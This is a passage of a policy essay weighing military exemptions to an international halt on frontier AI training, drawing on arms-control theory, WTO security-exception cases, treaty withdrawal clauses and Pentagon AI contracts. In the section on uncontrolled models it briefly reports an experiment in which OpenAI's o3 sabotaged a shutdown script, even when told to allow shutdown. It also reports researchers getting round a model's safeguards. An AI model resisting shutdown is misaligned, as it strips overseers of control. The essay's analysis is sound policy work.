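A halt would need both the United States and China, and their official statements of 2026 leave open whether either would insist on a military exemption. After Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September, the Chinese government's summary included the line "AI must be kept under human control". The American summary announced the Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes both summaries and points out that the arrangements include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November does not restrict training either.

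According to a Townhall column, Treasury Secretary Bessent had earlier named weaponisation and runaway AI as two risks the leaders needed to discuss. A government that worries mainly about a rival's AI weapons has a reason to keep its own military programme, but if it worries mainly about runaway AI, it has a reason to close everybody's, including its own.

### Getting both signatures

The political case for an exemption is that a halt would achieve little without both the United States and China, and neither will give up the military benefits of AI, so a halt has to leave their armed forces alone. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, defends the claim about military benefits in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire thinks the two countries' 2024 agreement to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches is probably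 the only one of its kind, and that they would not willingly forgo the advantages of AI in any other area.

But that argument is about using AI, which a halt on training would still allow. An army would give up only stronger models it had not yet trained, and its rival would give them up too. A ministry that fears the enemy's next model more than it wants its own would be better off under a halt. Supporters of an exemption can answer that a halt is worse for whichever side is ahead, since the other side may catch up to the limit while the leader is not allowed to go past it.

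McGuire would delay the bargain for that sort of reason. McGuire estimates that China is about eight months behind and that tighter chip export controls could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months, at which point Beijing would want a deal that put even modest limits on American AI. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, reports that American policymakers hold much the same view, but also gives a reason to doubt it. Past strategic arms treaties were made either between rough equals or after one side concluded it could not win, and Mahmood finds none in which a leader gave up its overall advantage. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, took the opposite position to McGuire's in September 2026 and urged both governments to start discussing how to slow frontier development. The view that democracies must stay ahead also has support in the industry,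 for example in Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*.

McGuire does not discuss exemptions, but the same figures suggest that one would benefit the United States more than China. McGuire estimates that China will make about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms this year, and Mahmood puts it at 4 per cent. If both militaries could train with whatever chips they had, the United States would keep most of its lead. An exemption that won the Pentagon's support could therefore lead China to refuse to sign the halt.

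### Inspection and military secrets

Defence ministries also object to a halt without exemptions on practical grounds. Inspectors verifying the halt at a military data centre would see information unrelated to AI that no state can reveal to a rival. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) incorporates this concern into a formal theory.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret and another can respond by arming too, by imposing sanctions or by going to war. A deal between them must meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating is not worthwhile. Under the security requirement, monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or out-arm the other than keep the deal.

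If we leave out their discounting of future gains, cheating does not pay when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, k is its cost, and G is what success would be worth to the cheating state. τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves the two states, which the monitoring state can offer as a reward and later withdraw. The left side is the expected punishment, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

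Suppose, in arbitrary units, that λ is 5 per cent, k is 5, S is 30 and G is 400. The chance of detection then has to be at least 47 per cent. If success is worth 600 instead of 400, it has to be at least 82 per cent. Frontier training probably requires a high chance of detection, because a much stronger model could be worth a great deal. Satellites are unlikely to show what chips are computing with that much certainty, so inspectors have to go inside data centres, and the security requirement then becomes a constraint.

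Weapons inspections in Iraq failed to reassure the United States, which invaded in 2003. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime. The United States and the Soviet Union had more success with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They dropped an early American proposal for inspections "anytime, anywhere" and agreed on narrower ones that protected other military secrets.

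For AI, the theory supports less intrusive inspection much more than it supports permission to train. Coe and Vaynman point to the nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Iran still had no right to build a bomb at those bases. A halt could likewise ban training in military data centres without opening them to inspectors. Such a ban would bind honest states more than dishonest ones, but a defector or an intercepted message could still expose a breach. Under an exemption, the same evidence would show only lawful work.

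### A reserve in case others cheat

A government that accepts the halt might still think it prudent to keep training advanced models to hold in reserve. Inspectors will miss some cheating, and a state that discovers it late may have only old models to counter a much stronger one. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any such agreement on similar grounds. They expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules, and they think the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. They cite Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser. A cheating state with a newer model of that kind could find flaws in a rival's networks that the rival's older models had missed.

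Coe and Vaynman's theory gives this argument some support. They observe that limiting a technically proficient state to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to zero, because the state would gain less by cheating. If a modest reserve on each side cut G from 600 to 400 in the example above, the required chance of detection would fall from 82 to 47 per cent.

But a reserve also keeps a trained team, working code and a recent model ready for a breakout, a rapid move to the forbidden capability before others can respond. If it raised λ from 5 to 8 per cent, the chance of detection would have to be 89 per cent, even with G at 400. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate that a reserve helps only if the reduction in the gain from cheating outweighs the increase in its speed.

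It is also hard to say how big the reserve should be. It has to match the best model a rival might have trained in secret, and the state that wants the reserve doesn't know how good that model is. Supporters could settle for something smaller, such as idle chips and a team that starts training only after somebody catches a state cheating. That would be much safer than an active training programme, but training a new frontier model takes months, which a state under attack might not have.

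### Telling military training from civilian training

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe ask why states have controlled some technologies with both civilian and military uses but not others. They look at two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. When it is low, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is high, a close inspection reveals more unrelated secrets.

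"Dual Use Deception" uses the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely integrated and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Any inspection of them good enough to catch cheating would also expose too much about a state's other military capabilities. Across 24 military technologies, the paper found that agreements had failed for nearly all those in the dead zone, including drones and cyber weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration rejected a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons because systems built for other missions could also attack satellites, and inspecting those systems would have revealed too much. Nuclear technology is easier to inspect because a plant that enriches uranium for a power station or a bomb does little else, so states could let inspectors in without exposing the rest of their forces.

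Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone because outsiders cannot easily see its purpose and it is likely to be built into many military and civilian systems. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) suggest an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications, but Vaynman and Volpe think outsiders cannot make that separation.

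A halt on all large training runs does not depend on that separation. Inspectors would have to tell a large run from other heavy computing, such as serving a model to millions of users, but they would not need to know the model's purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles. That would have been easier to check than a ban on tanks alone, but it would have deprived the economy of lorries. With a military exemption, inspectors who found a large run would also have to decide whether it was really for defence. The theory's point about distinguishability is therefore a reason not to exempt the military. The problem of integration remains, since a military data centre may hold many other secrets.

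Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to limit how others use AI than what AI they possess. The American and Chinese understandings on human control limit use in this way. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that, under such limits, states can respond only after the damage is done. The dead zone is also not inevitable. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead rivals that expect deception to take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

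### A model that nobody controls

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He argued that nobody knows how to keep control of an AI much smarter than people, and that an uncontrolled one would be equally dangerous to everyone whether a military or a company trained it.

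Anyone who wants both a limit and an exemption faces a dilemma. If the limit is low enough that models somewhat above it are safe, every ministry and hospital has a good case for exceeding it. But if models above the limit might escape control, a ministry has no better claim to an exemption than a hospital does.

Defenders of an exemption can reply that armed forces are good at guarding dangerous things and could train models on isolated networks. But guards and fences mainly keep people out, and the model itself may resist control. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose all AI arms control, describe a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When expressly told to allow the shutdown, the model still interfered in 7 of 100. (They disclose in a footnote that an AI model largely wrote this part of their article.) These tests were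 contrived, and a military laboratory might do better. But a ministry that wants a model for cyber operations will eventually have to connect it to systems outside the isolated network.

Yudkowsky's argument is a strong reason to prefer a halt with no military exemption to a halt with one. It is a weaker reason to reject a halt with an exemption if the alternative is no halt, because two military programmes would make fewer attempts to build advanced AI than two militaries and a dozen companies. People who think advanced AI can be controlled will also reject the argument's premise.

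### Rival programmes and outside checks

Exempt programmes can also lead rival states to expand their own. Neither government can see how large the other's classified project is or what it is for, so a cautious government plans for the worst and each side does more. Lonergan quotes Trump saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", and a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned of "strategic miscalculation" from military AI. With companies' frontier training halted, the two exempt programmes would probably be the most advanced AI projects in the world, and each government would watch the other's closely.

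The two countries are already racing, but a halt is supposed to change that, so an exemption would still make a difference. A better argument for allowing exemptions is that the parties could cap both programmes and report their size. This would help only if each side could check the other's figures, and a government that demanded an exemption to avoid inspection would then have to give up much of what it wanted.

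Secrecy also reduces safety at home. Outsiders find faults that developers miss, and a classified programme excludes most outsiders, so its faults are likely to last longer. In June 2026, according to Dodge and Hochberg, Anthropic withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release after the US Commerce Department demanded export controls on them. This reportedly happened because researchers at Amazon had shown how to get round the models' safeguards. They would presumably not have had access to a secret military model.

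A ministry could hire reviewers with security clearances, some of them excellent, but there would be few of them, and they would usually answer to the people who wanted the model finished. Secrecy has one advantage under a halt, because others cannot use secret methods to train strong models with less computation. The safest arrangement might be to keep the methods secret and let independent reviewers test the models, though a ministry could easily keep the methods secret and not allow the independent tests.

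### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states can deter one another from seeking AI dominance. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In the paper's account, a state close to decisive superiority would threaten its rivals' survival. Data centres are vulnerable, so the rivals could disrupt training with cyberattacks or, if those failed, bomb the site. Governments that expect this will hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

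If they are right, an exemption would give a military programme legal cover but little protection from attack. The prospect of dominance provokes the attack, and a rival would fear a lawful model as much as an unlawful one. If the programme were secret, a rival might be unable to tell a modest project from a bid for dominance, and attack it. Governments may be unwilling to bomb a nuclear power's data centre, but cyberattacks are easier to deny, and even a small chance of one gives the owner of an exempt programme a reason to show that it is modest.

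Showing this requires inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman's security requirement is especially important when the other side has openly threatened sabotage. Inspectors would reveal little by confirming the location of a large data centre, since foreign intelligence can probably see it already. But they would also see its power supply, cooling and network links, the details a saboteur would most want to know.

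## Who decides what counts as national security

Many treaties let the state that wants an exception decide whether it qualifies, through what lawyers call a self-judging clause. If a halt's military exemption were self-judging, a defence ministry's training run would be legal whenever its own government thought it necessary.

National-security exemptions have been tested most publicly in trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers, restricts tariffs and discrimination between trading partners. Article XXI allows exceptions for security, and governments have argued since the 1940s about who decides when they apply.

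### "Which it considers necessary"

Article XXI(b), reproduced in the IELP Blog's *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), lets a state take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three circumstances. The action must relate to nuclear materials, or to trade in arms and other military supplies, or the state must take it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

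On the subjective reading, "which it considers" applies to everything that follows. The state decides whether its action is necessary and whether there is an emergency, and no tribunal can contradict it. The United States has long held this view, and in a submission quoted in *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024) it called national security questions "political matters not susceptible for review". On the objective reading, the state judges only what is necessary, and a tribunal can check whether one of the three circumstances exists. The same article favours the objective reading, based on state practice going back to a 1949 dispute over American export controls.

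Article XXI(a) gets less attention, but it would matter more to inspectors. It lets a state withhold any information whose disclosure the state considers contrary to its essential security interests, and no list of circumstances limits this right. If negotiators copied it into a halt agreement, a government could refuse to declare its chips without citing a war or an emergency.

### Russia's transit restrictions

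A WTO panel first interpreted Article XXI in 2019, after Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on goods in transit. Russia argued that invoking the article put its measures outside the panel's jurisdiction. The panel disagreed and adopted the objective reading.

The panel then applied a two-part test. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state, and found that Russia's relations with Ukraine had met that definition since 2014. The panel was more deferential about the response. A state may define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, so it cannot simply relabel ordinary trade interests as security. It must explain those interests, in more detail the further the situation is from war, and its measures must not be implausible as a way of protecting them.

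Russia passed the test and won the case. WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019, three weeks after its release, according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*.

### American steel duties

The United States lost on the first part of the test. In 2018 the Trump administration had imposed duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium under Section 232, a 1962 law that allows tariffs on national-security grounds. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained, and the same three panellists heard all four cases (Raja 2022, *US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal*).

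The American evidence included G7 and OECD statements about global excess steelmaking capacity. In China's case against the United States, the WTO panel report (2022) concluded that the evidence did not establish a war or other emergency in international relations, and recommended that the United States bring the duties into line with its obligations. The IELP Blog had instead predicted in 2019 that American military operations abroad would count as an emergency and that the hard part would be connecting steel tariffs to them.

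On the day the reports came out, the US Trade Representative's spokesperson rejected the panels' authority over security questions and said the duties would stay (USTR, 2022). The United States then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because countries could not agree on appointments. This put the disputes on hold indefinitely, as the law firm Wiley explained in *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*. The United States has since used Section 232 often. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps* describes a wave of new tariffs and investigations, and Santos (2026), in *Mexico Steel Tariffs Seen Lasting 8+ Months*, reports that the rate on steel was 50 per cent by November 2026.

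The rulings clarified the law, but the tariffs stayed in place. The Appellate Body's lack of members made the rulings easier to defy, but the United States had already announced that it would ignore them.

The panels' test would probably restrain governments even less under a halt than it does in trade. It catches governments that use security as a pretext, but a defence ministry training a model for intelligence analysis would have a real security purpose. If the ministry planned a run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations, its lawyers would cite tension with a rival as the emergency and could easily show that a better model was a plausible response. The other parties would object mainly to the danger of the run, which the test doesn't cover.

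### The American proposal of 2026

In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), the United States argues that litigating security questions damages the WTO as a forum for negotiation. It wants members to formally adopt the subjective reading of the security exceptions. The key passage, quoted in the IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), would let each state decide for itself what is necessary and whether the required circumstances exist. A panel would only note that the state had invoked the exception. Policy Interns' *Wishing to Overhaul American-Led WTO Reform Post-MC14* (2026) reports that the ministerial conference where the United States pursued the idea produced little.

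The Biden administration had proposed a similar interpretation in December 2024, along with a remedy for states harmed by another state's security measure. They could bring a "non-violation" claim for compensation, which doesn't require a ruling that the measure was illegal. This can work in trade because the injured state can withdraw concessions of equal value. Under a halt, the obvious equivalent to one side's training run is a run of the same size by the other. That might satisfy both governments, but it would double the training the halt was supposed to prevent.

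Both administrations wanted to keep judges from reviewing American security decisions. A US delegation negotiating a halt would very likely start from the same position.

### Leaving for "extraordinary events"

Withdrawal clauses in arms-control treaties are usually self-judging as well. The departing state decides whether "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It normally has to describe those events in its notice, but nobody has to agree with the description.

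| Agreement | Notice | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Article X | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article XIII | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XVI | 90 days | Extraordinary events |
| New START, Article XIV | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, Article XV | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
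| Outer Space Treaty, Article XVI | 1 year | None |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, Article 17 | 12 months | Extraordinary events; no exit during an armed conflict |
| Scher and colleagues, Article XV | 12 months | Extraordinary events; the state gives up its large AI clusters |
| Finke | 4 months | Extraordinary events |

The GATT lets a state set aside its trade obligations in wartime, but the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons keeps a state bound during war, since that is when the temptation to build a bomb is strongest. The same reasoning applies to a halt on AI training, though no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty.

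North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and argued that it had only one day of notice left to serve. Many parties still do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and continued testing despite the sanctions that followed.

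The American exit from the ABM Treaty was orderly by comparison. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. He argued that the treaty hindered the development of defences against missiles from terrorists or rogue states, and did not accuse Russia of breaking it. The treaty forbade something the government had come to want, and no one had the power to rule that this was not an extraordinary event justifying withdrawal. The United States also had a head start on missile defence, because the treaty had allowed a good deal of research on it.

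Scher and colleagues accept that a state will judge its own reasons for leaving, so they make leaving harder and riskier. During the twelve months' notice, the departing state must place its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under control approved by the Executive Council, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, the remaining members may still sabotage or attack any project that appears to be aimed at superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

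The United States and China seem unlikely to hand over their chips, since a government that leaves a halt presumably does so to use them. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that let each power permanently shut off the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep approving them. A defence ministry would resist these even more than inspection, because a rival could use them in a war.

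### What four months are worth

Finke's paper of July 2026 recommends a five-year agreement, with a possible two-year extension, during which a new organisation would work out when larger training runs could safely resume. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have joined and that a state outside the agreement might catch up. Four months' notice of withdrawal would match the fastest data-centre build so far. That is cautious, since the fastest planned build of a one-gigawatt data centre takes twelve months, though Finke warns that construction could speed up. Four months is also short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier survey. If no outside state could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

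Omitting a withdrawal clause would not entirely prevent states from leaving the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can sometimes withdraw after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks a realistic chance that an outsider will overtake the signatories might qualify.

Finke's calculation covers a race between signatories and an outsider. In a race between two signatories, the four months give a much bigger advantage to the one with an exempt programme. Suppose two governments give notice on the same day and each owns 10,000 H100-equivalents, but only one has an exemption, with no ceiling on compute. That government can keep training throughout the notice period. At half their peak speed, its chips perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 120 days, enough for ten models of the size the ministry wanted. When the notice expires, it has a finished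 model that its staff have already tested.

The other government can spend those months hiring, buying chips, building a data centre and practising on small runs. It can start its first run above the limit on the day its notice expires. With the same chips, it will need another four months to match what its rival has already done, and longer if its first large run fails.

The gap would be narrower under Finke's agreement than under MIRI's, because companies could keep improving their methods below Finke's limit and a government without an exemption could call on their engineers. Under MIRI's research restrictions, such a government would find fewer people with recent experience. Stricter limits on everyone else therefore make an exempt programme more valuable when a country leaves the agreement.

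Negotiators could suspend the exemption on the day a state gives notice. But the state could train its model before giving notice, so the suspension would help only if the exemption already limited how far the programme could go.

### Four possible deciders

If each state decides for itself what counts as national security, it can act at once and keep its secrets. A halt on those terms would attract the most signatures but also permit the most training. Such a self-judging clause can still be better than leaving defence out of the agreement, because a state has to invoke it. Negotiators could require states to invoke it publicly, as the American proposal for the WTO would in effect do, so that the other parties would at least learn that a programme existed.

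A joint council could respond much faster than the WTO. In the dispute procedure that Scher and colleagues drafted, a state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. But the accused state may be one of the council's two initial members. Barring a member from voting on its own project would leave its chief rival as the only judge, which neither member would accept. A larger council would be fairer, but either power would find it harder to join.

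A technical body is better placed to establish facts, such as how many operations a run used and whether the model can write malware. It has no special expertise in deciding whether an intelligence service's need outweighs the danger. Finke raises a similar problem with asking experts when a halt may be relaxed, because governments might weigh unemployment, misuse and loss of control differently from the experts and resent losing the choice. A technical body would be most useful if the exemption were defined by things it could measure, such as a maximum number of operations at a named site, and did not mention essential security.

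A court would be more independent than a council, but it would be slow and might have to decide without the secret evidence. According to *米国－通商拡大法232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置* (Kobayashi, 2024), countries began filing complaints about the American steel duties in April 2018, and the panels reported in December 2022. The ministry's training run would take twelve days, so it could finish years before a ruling. Winning in court also does not necessarily give a state the right to retaliate. China won its steel case, but it had already imposed retaliatory tariffs, and another panel ruled against those in August 2023. USTR (2023) welcomed that ruling, partly because the panel recognised the American duties as security measures.

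Whichever body decides, who benefits from delay depends on whether training can begin before the decision. At the WTO, a security measure stays in force while the case proceeds, so delay helps the state that invoked the exception. If a halt required approval first, delay would help everyone else, because a slow court or a deadlocked council would keep training from starting. A government might accept that for a research project planned years ahead, but in a crisis it probably would not wait. If the agreement offered no faster decision, the government could give notice and withdraw.

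## How contractors come under a government exemption

The Pentagon gets its frontier models from companies that also sell to the public. If a halt included a military exemption, the Pentagon would probably ask one of those companies to continue training. Whether the company could legally agree would depend on the exemption's scope.

### Who does the work, what it is for and where it happens

Suppose a defence ministry hires a company to train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and the company also wants to sell the model to the public. An agreement could base the exemption on which organisation does the work, what the work is for or where it happens.

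If an exemption covers defence ministries "and their contractors", a company qualifies as soon as it signs a contract with a ministry. Unless the text restricts it, the exemption also covers everything else the company trains, so a company with a small contract to sort sonar recordings could train a frontier model for the public. Negotiators could limit the exemption to work under the contract, but a ministry can still order a general-purpose model and let the company keep a copy.

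A strict purpose test, like the EU AI Act's "exclusively" wording, would not exempt a training run if the company plans to sell the model to the public. But the company's plans can change after training, or it can pre-train one model for a defence ministry and then post-train two versions, one for the ministry's analysts and one for customers. Nearly all the computation goes into the shared model, which had a military purpose when the company trained it.

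A place test exempts only training at named government sites. A company's own data centre is therefore not exempt, whoever the customer is, and inspectors can apply the rule without asking what a model is for. This test is the hardest of the three to widen, although a ministry could lease a company's data centre and add it to the list. The test also doesn't restrict where the finished weights go, so it would need a separate ban on taking results off the site.

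### Export controls as a precedent

American export law already combines these tests. Companies need a licence to send many goods, software and technical documents abroad, but the rules exempt the government and some of its contractors. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) mainly cover goods with both civilian and military uses, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and other defence articles.

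An exception in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) lets an agency export items "solely for its official use" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The exception also covers contractor staff who give the agency administrative, managerial, scientific or technical support, but only when they work in a facility that the government owns or operates, or under a government employee's direct supervision. Private security guards do not qualify, even on a government site.

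Other paragraphs of the exception are looser. A company may export items under a contract with an agency if the items are solely for the agency's use and go to an American person or firm. It may export microelectronics whenever such a contract provides for it, regardless of site or supervision. Exports for joint programmes with foreign governments need written permission from the head of the agency or a delegate, listing the items, the users and any restrictions.

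The ITAR exemption in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Transfers by or for the United States Government*, requires contractors to stay within the scope of their contract and meet one of three further conditions. They must work in a government-controlled facility, have a government employee responsible for preventing diversion, or get a State Department official's approval at an agency's request. A contractor can therefore work in its own building if a government employee is responsible for preventing diversion. If a halt copied this rule, the officer overseeing a company's data centre could work for the ministry that wanted the model.

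A 2019 rule change also extended the ITAR exemption to cover permanent as well as temporary exports, and third parties acting for the government (Federal Register, 2019). The *DoD Exemption Guidelines Summary*, from the Pentagon's technology security agency (DTSA), justifies the change by saying that the government had already vetted these transfers in other ways. That is a reasonable argument for sparing officials duplicate paperwork, but a defence ministry could make the same argument about any training run it had reviewed itself.

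Under both sets of rules, a contractor generally needs fresh approval before passing an item to a user, or putting it to a use, that the exemption does not cover. This is the closest precedent for a rule against moving an exempt model into a commercial product. It suits physical goods such as radar sets better than software, because a contractor can sell a copy of a model without the original going missing.

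Exporters using these exceptions do not apply for a licence, so licensing officials may not examine a transfer beforehand. They usually have to file an electronic record, which investigators can use later, but a training run crosses no border and creates no customs record. Enforcement cases also show how a purpose test can fail. In 2012 Pratt & Whitney Canada pleaded guilty to an American export offence over engine software that helped China develop its Z-10 attack helicopter. Its Chinese customer had spoken of a civilian version, which the company's own marketing staff doubted. The case did not involve a government exception, but a contractor hoping to sell a model would have just as little reason to question a convenient account of its purpose.

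About forty governments coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. They agree on lists of items to control, but the Arrangement leaves all measures to national law and "national discretion", so each government decides alone whether to allow a particular export. If a halt worked this way, each state would decide who counted as a contractor, and one could classify its entire AI industry as contractors. This would be much like a self-judging clause, except that no state would have to invoke it publicly.

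### A contract that overrides the law

Section 5(d) of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) exempts a developer from the act to the extent that the act "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal government entity. The act applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish information about each model they deploy and report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government.

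The word "strictly" keeps the exception fairly narrow. A contract that made compliance awkward would probably not qualify, but one that barred the company from telling state officials about a classified model probably would. The company would still have to comply for its other models. Because the law is about transparency, the exception would leave the state without some reports.

The California clause would do far more damage in a halt. A contract for a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations strictly conflicts with a limit of 10²⁴, so the contract itself would create the exemption, and its only parties would be the agency and the developer, which both want the model. The clause also doesn't mention defence, so a contract with the postal service would qualify.

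### The Pentagon's suppliers

In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The contracts provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The military may give the companies test datasets and briefings on its operations, and the companies brief the military on their current and future models. A February 2026 amendment also provides for OpenAI to place engineers with military commands.

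One document in the release describes "OpenAI Mission Models", versions for national-security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was a draft and the final contract has no such wording, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A later amendment, for classified networks, keeps the heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the text beneath it is blacked out. Refinement presumably means further training of a commercial model. If so, these projects already fall on the line an exemption would have to draw between commercial and military training, since a company's public and military versions share most of their training.

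A January strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, makes this dependence on commercial models a deliberate policy. It calls for the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes that a primary criterion for buying them. It also orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. The memorandum accepts "the risks of imperfect alignment" on the grounds that moving too slowly is riskier.

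That plan relies on companies continuing to release better models. Under a halt they would stop, and the Pentagon would have to commission its own models or keep using old ones. The memorandum also creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. If the United States implemented a halt only through departmental policy, the board could presumably waive it for a military project, but it could not waive an act of Congress.

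By May 2026 the list of suppliers had grown to eight: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced that all eight would deploy their technology on classified networks. Senator Warren (2026) complained in July that the department had given Congress almost no details of the contracts, and asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not publicly released a model. In August ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI portal (Vincent, 2026). An exemption for "defence contractors" would therefore cover much of the American AI industry as soon as it took effect.

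### When a contractor refuses

Anthropic is missing from the list because it refused the Pentagon's terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared that Claude posed a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

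Courts have split over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California called one version of the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In November Morse thought the full court was likely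 to rehear the case (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The Pentagon began moving its classified work to other companies' models without waiting for the courts. Emil Michael, an official, told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that about 90 per cent of the work had been moved by September. He conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

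The threat of exclusion would be much stronger under a halt. Anthropic lost a customer in 2026 but could still train models for other customers. If only government contractors could train above the limit, losing the contract would end a company's frontier work, and few companies would risk that over a clause about surveillance. A ministry with only one capable contractor would be in a weak position too, so it would have good reason to keep several exempt programmes going.

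A government may also be able to compel companies to work for it. Since 1950 the Defense Production Act has let American presidents require companies to put defence orders ahead of other orders. It is unclear whether a president could use it to make a developer train a model it does not want to build.

Much less is publicly known about how China's government deals with reluctant developers. Article 7 of its National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and the policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages companies to share technology with the armed forces. A Chinese company would probably find it harder than Anthropic did to refuse in public and then sue. Foreign governments might therefore treat every large Chinese developer as a potential contractor, whatever the terms of its contracts.

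### How results leave an exempt project

Even a project that stays within a military exemption can improve civilian AI, because what it produces is easy to take elsewhere. A contract can restrict such transfers, but every restriction has a weakness.

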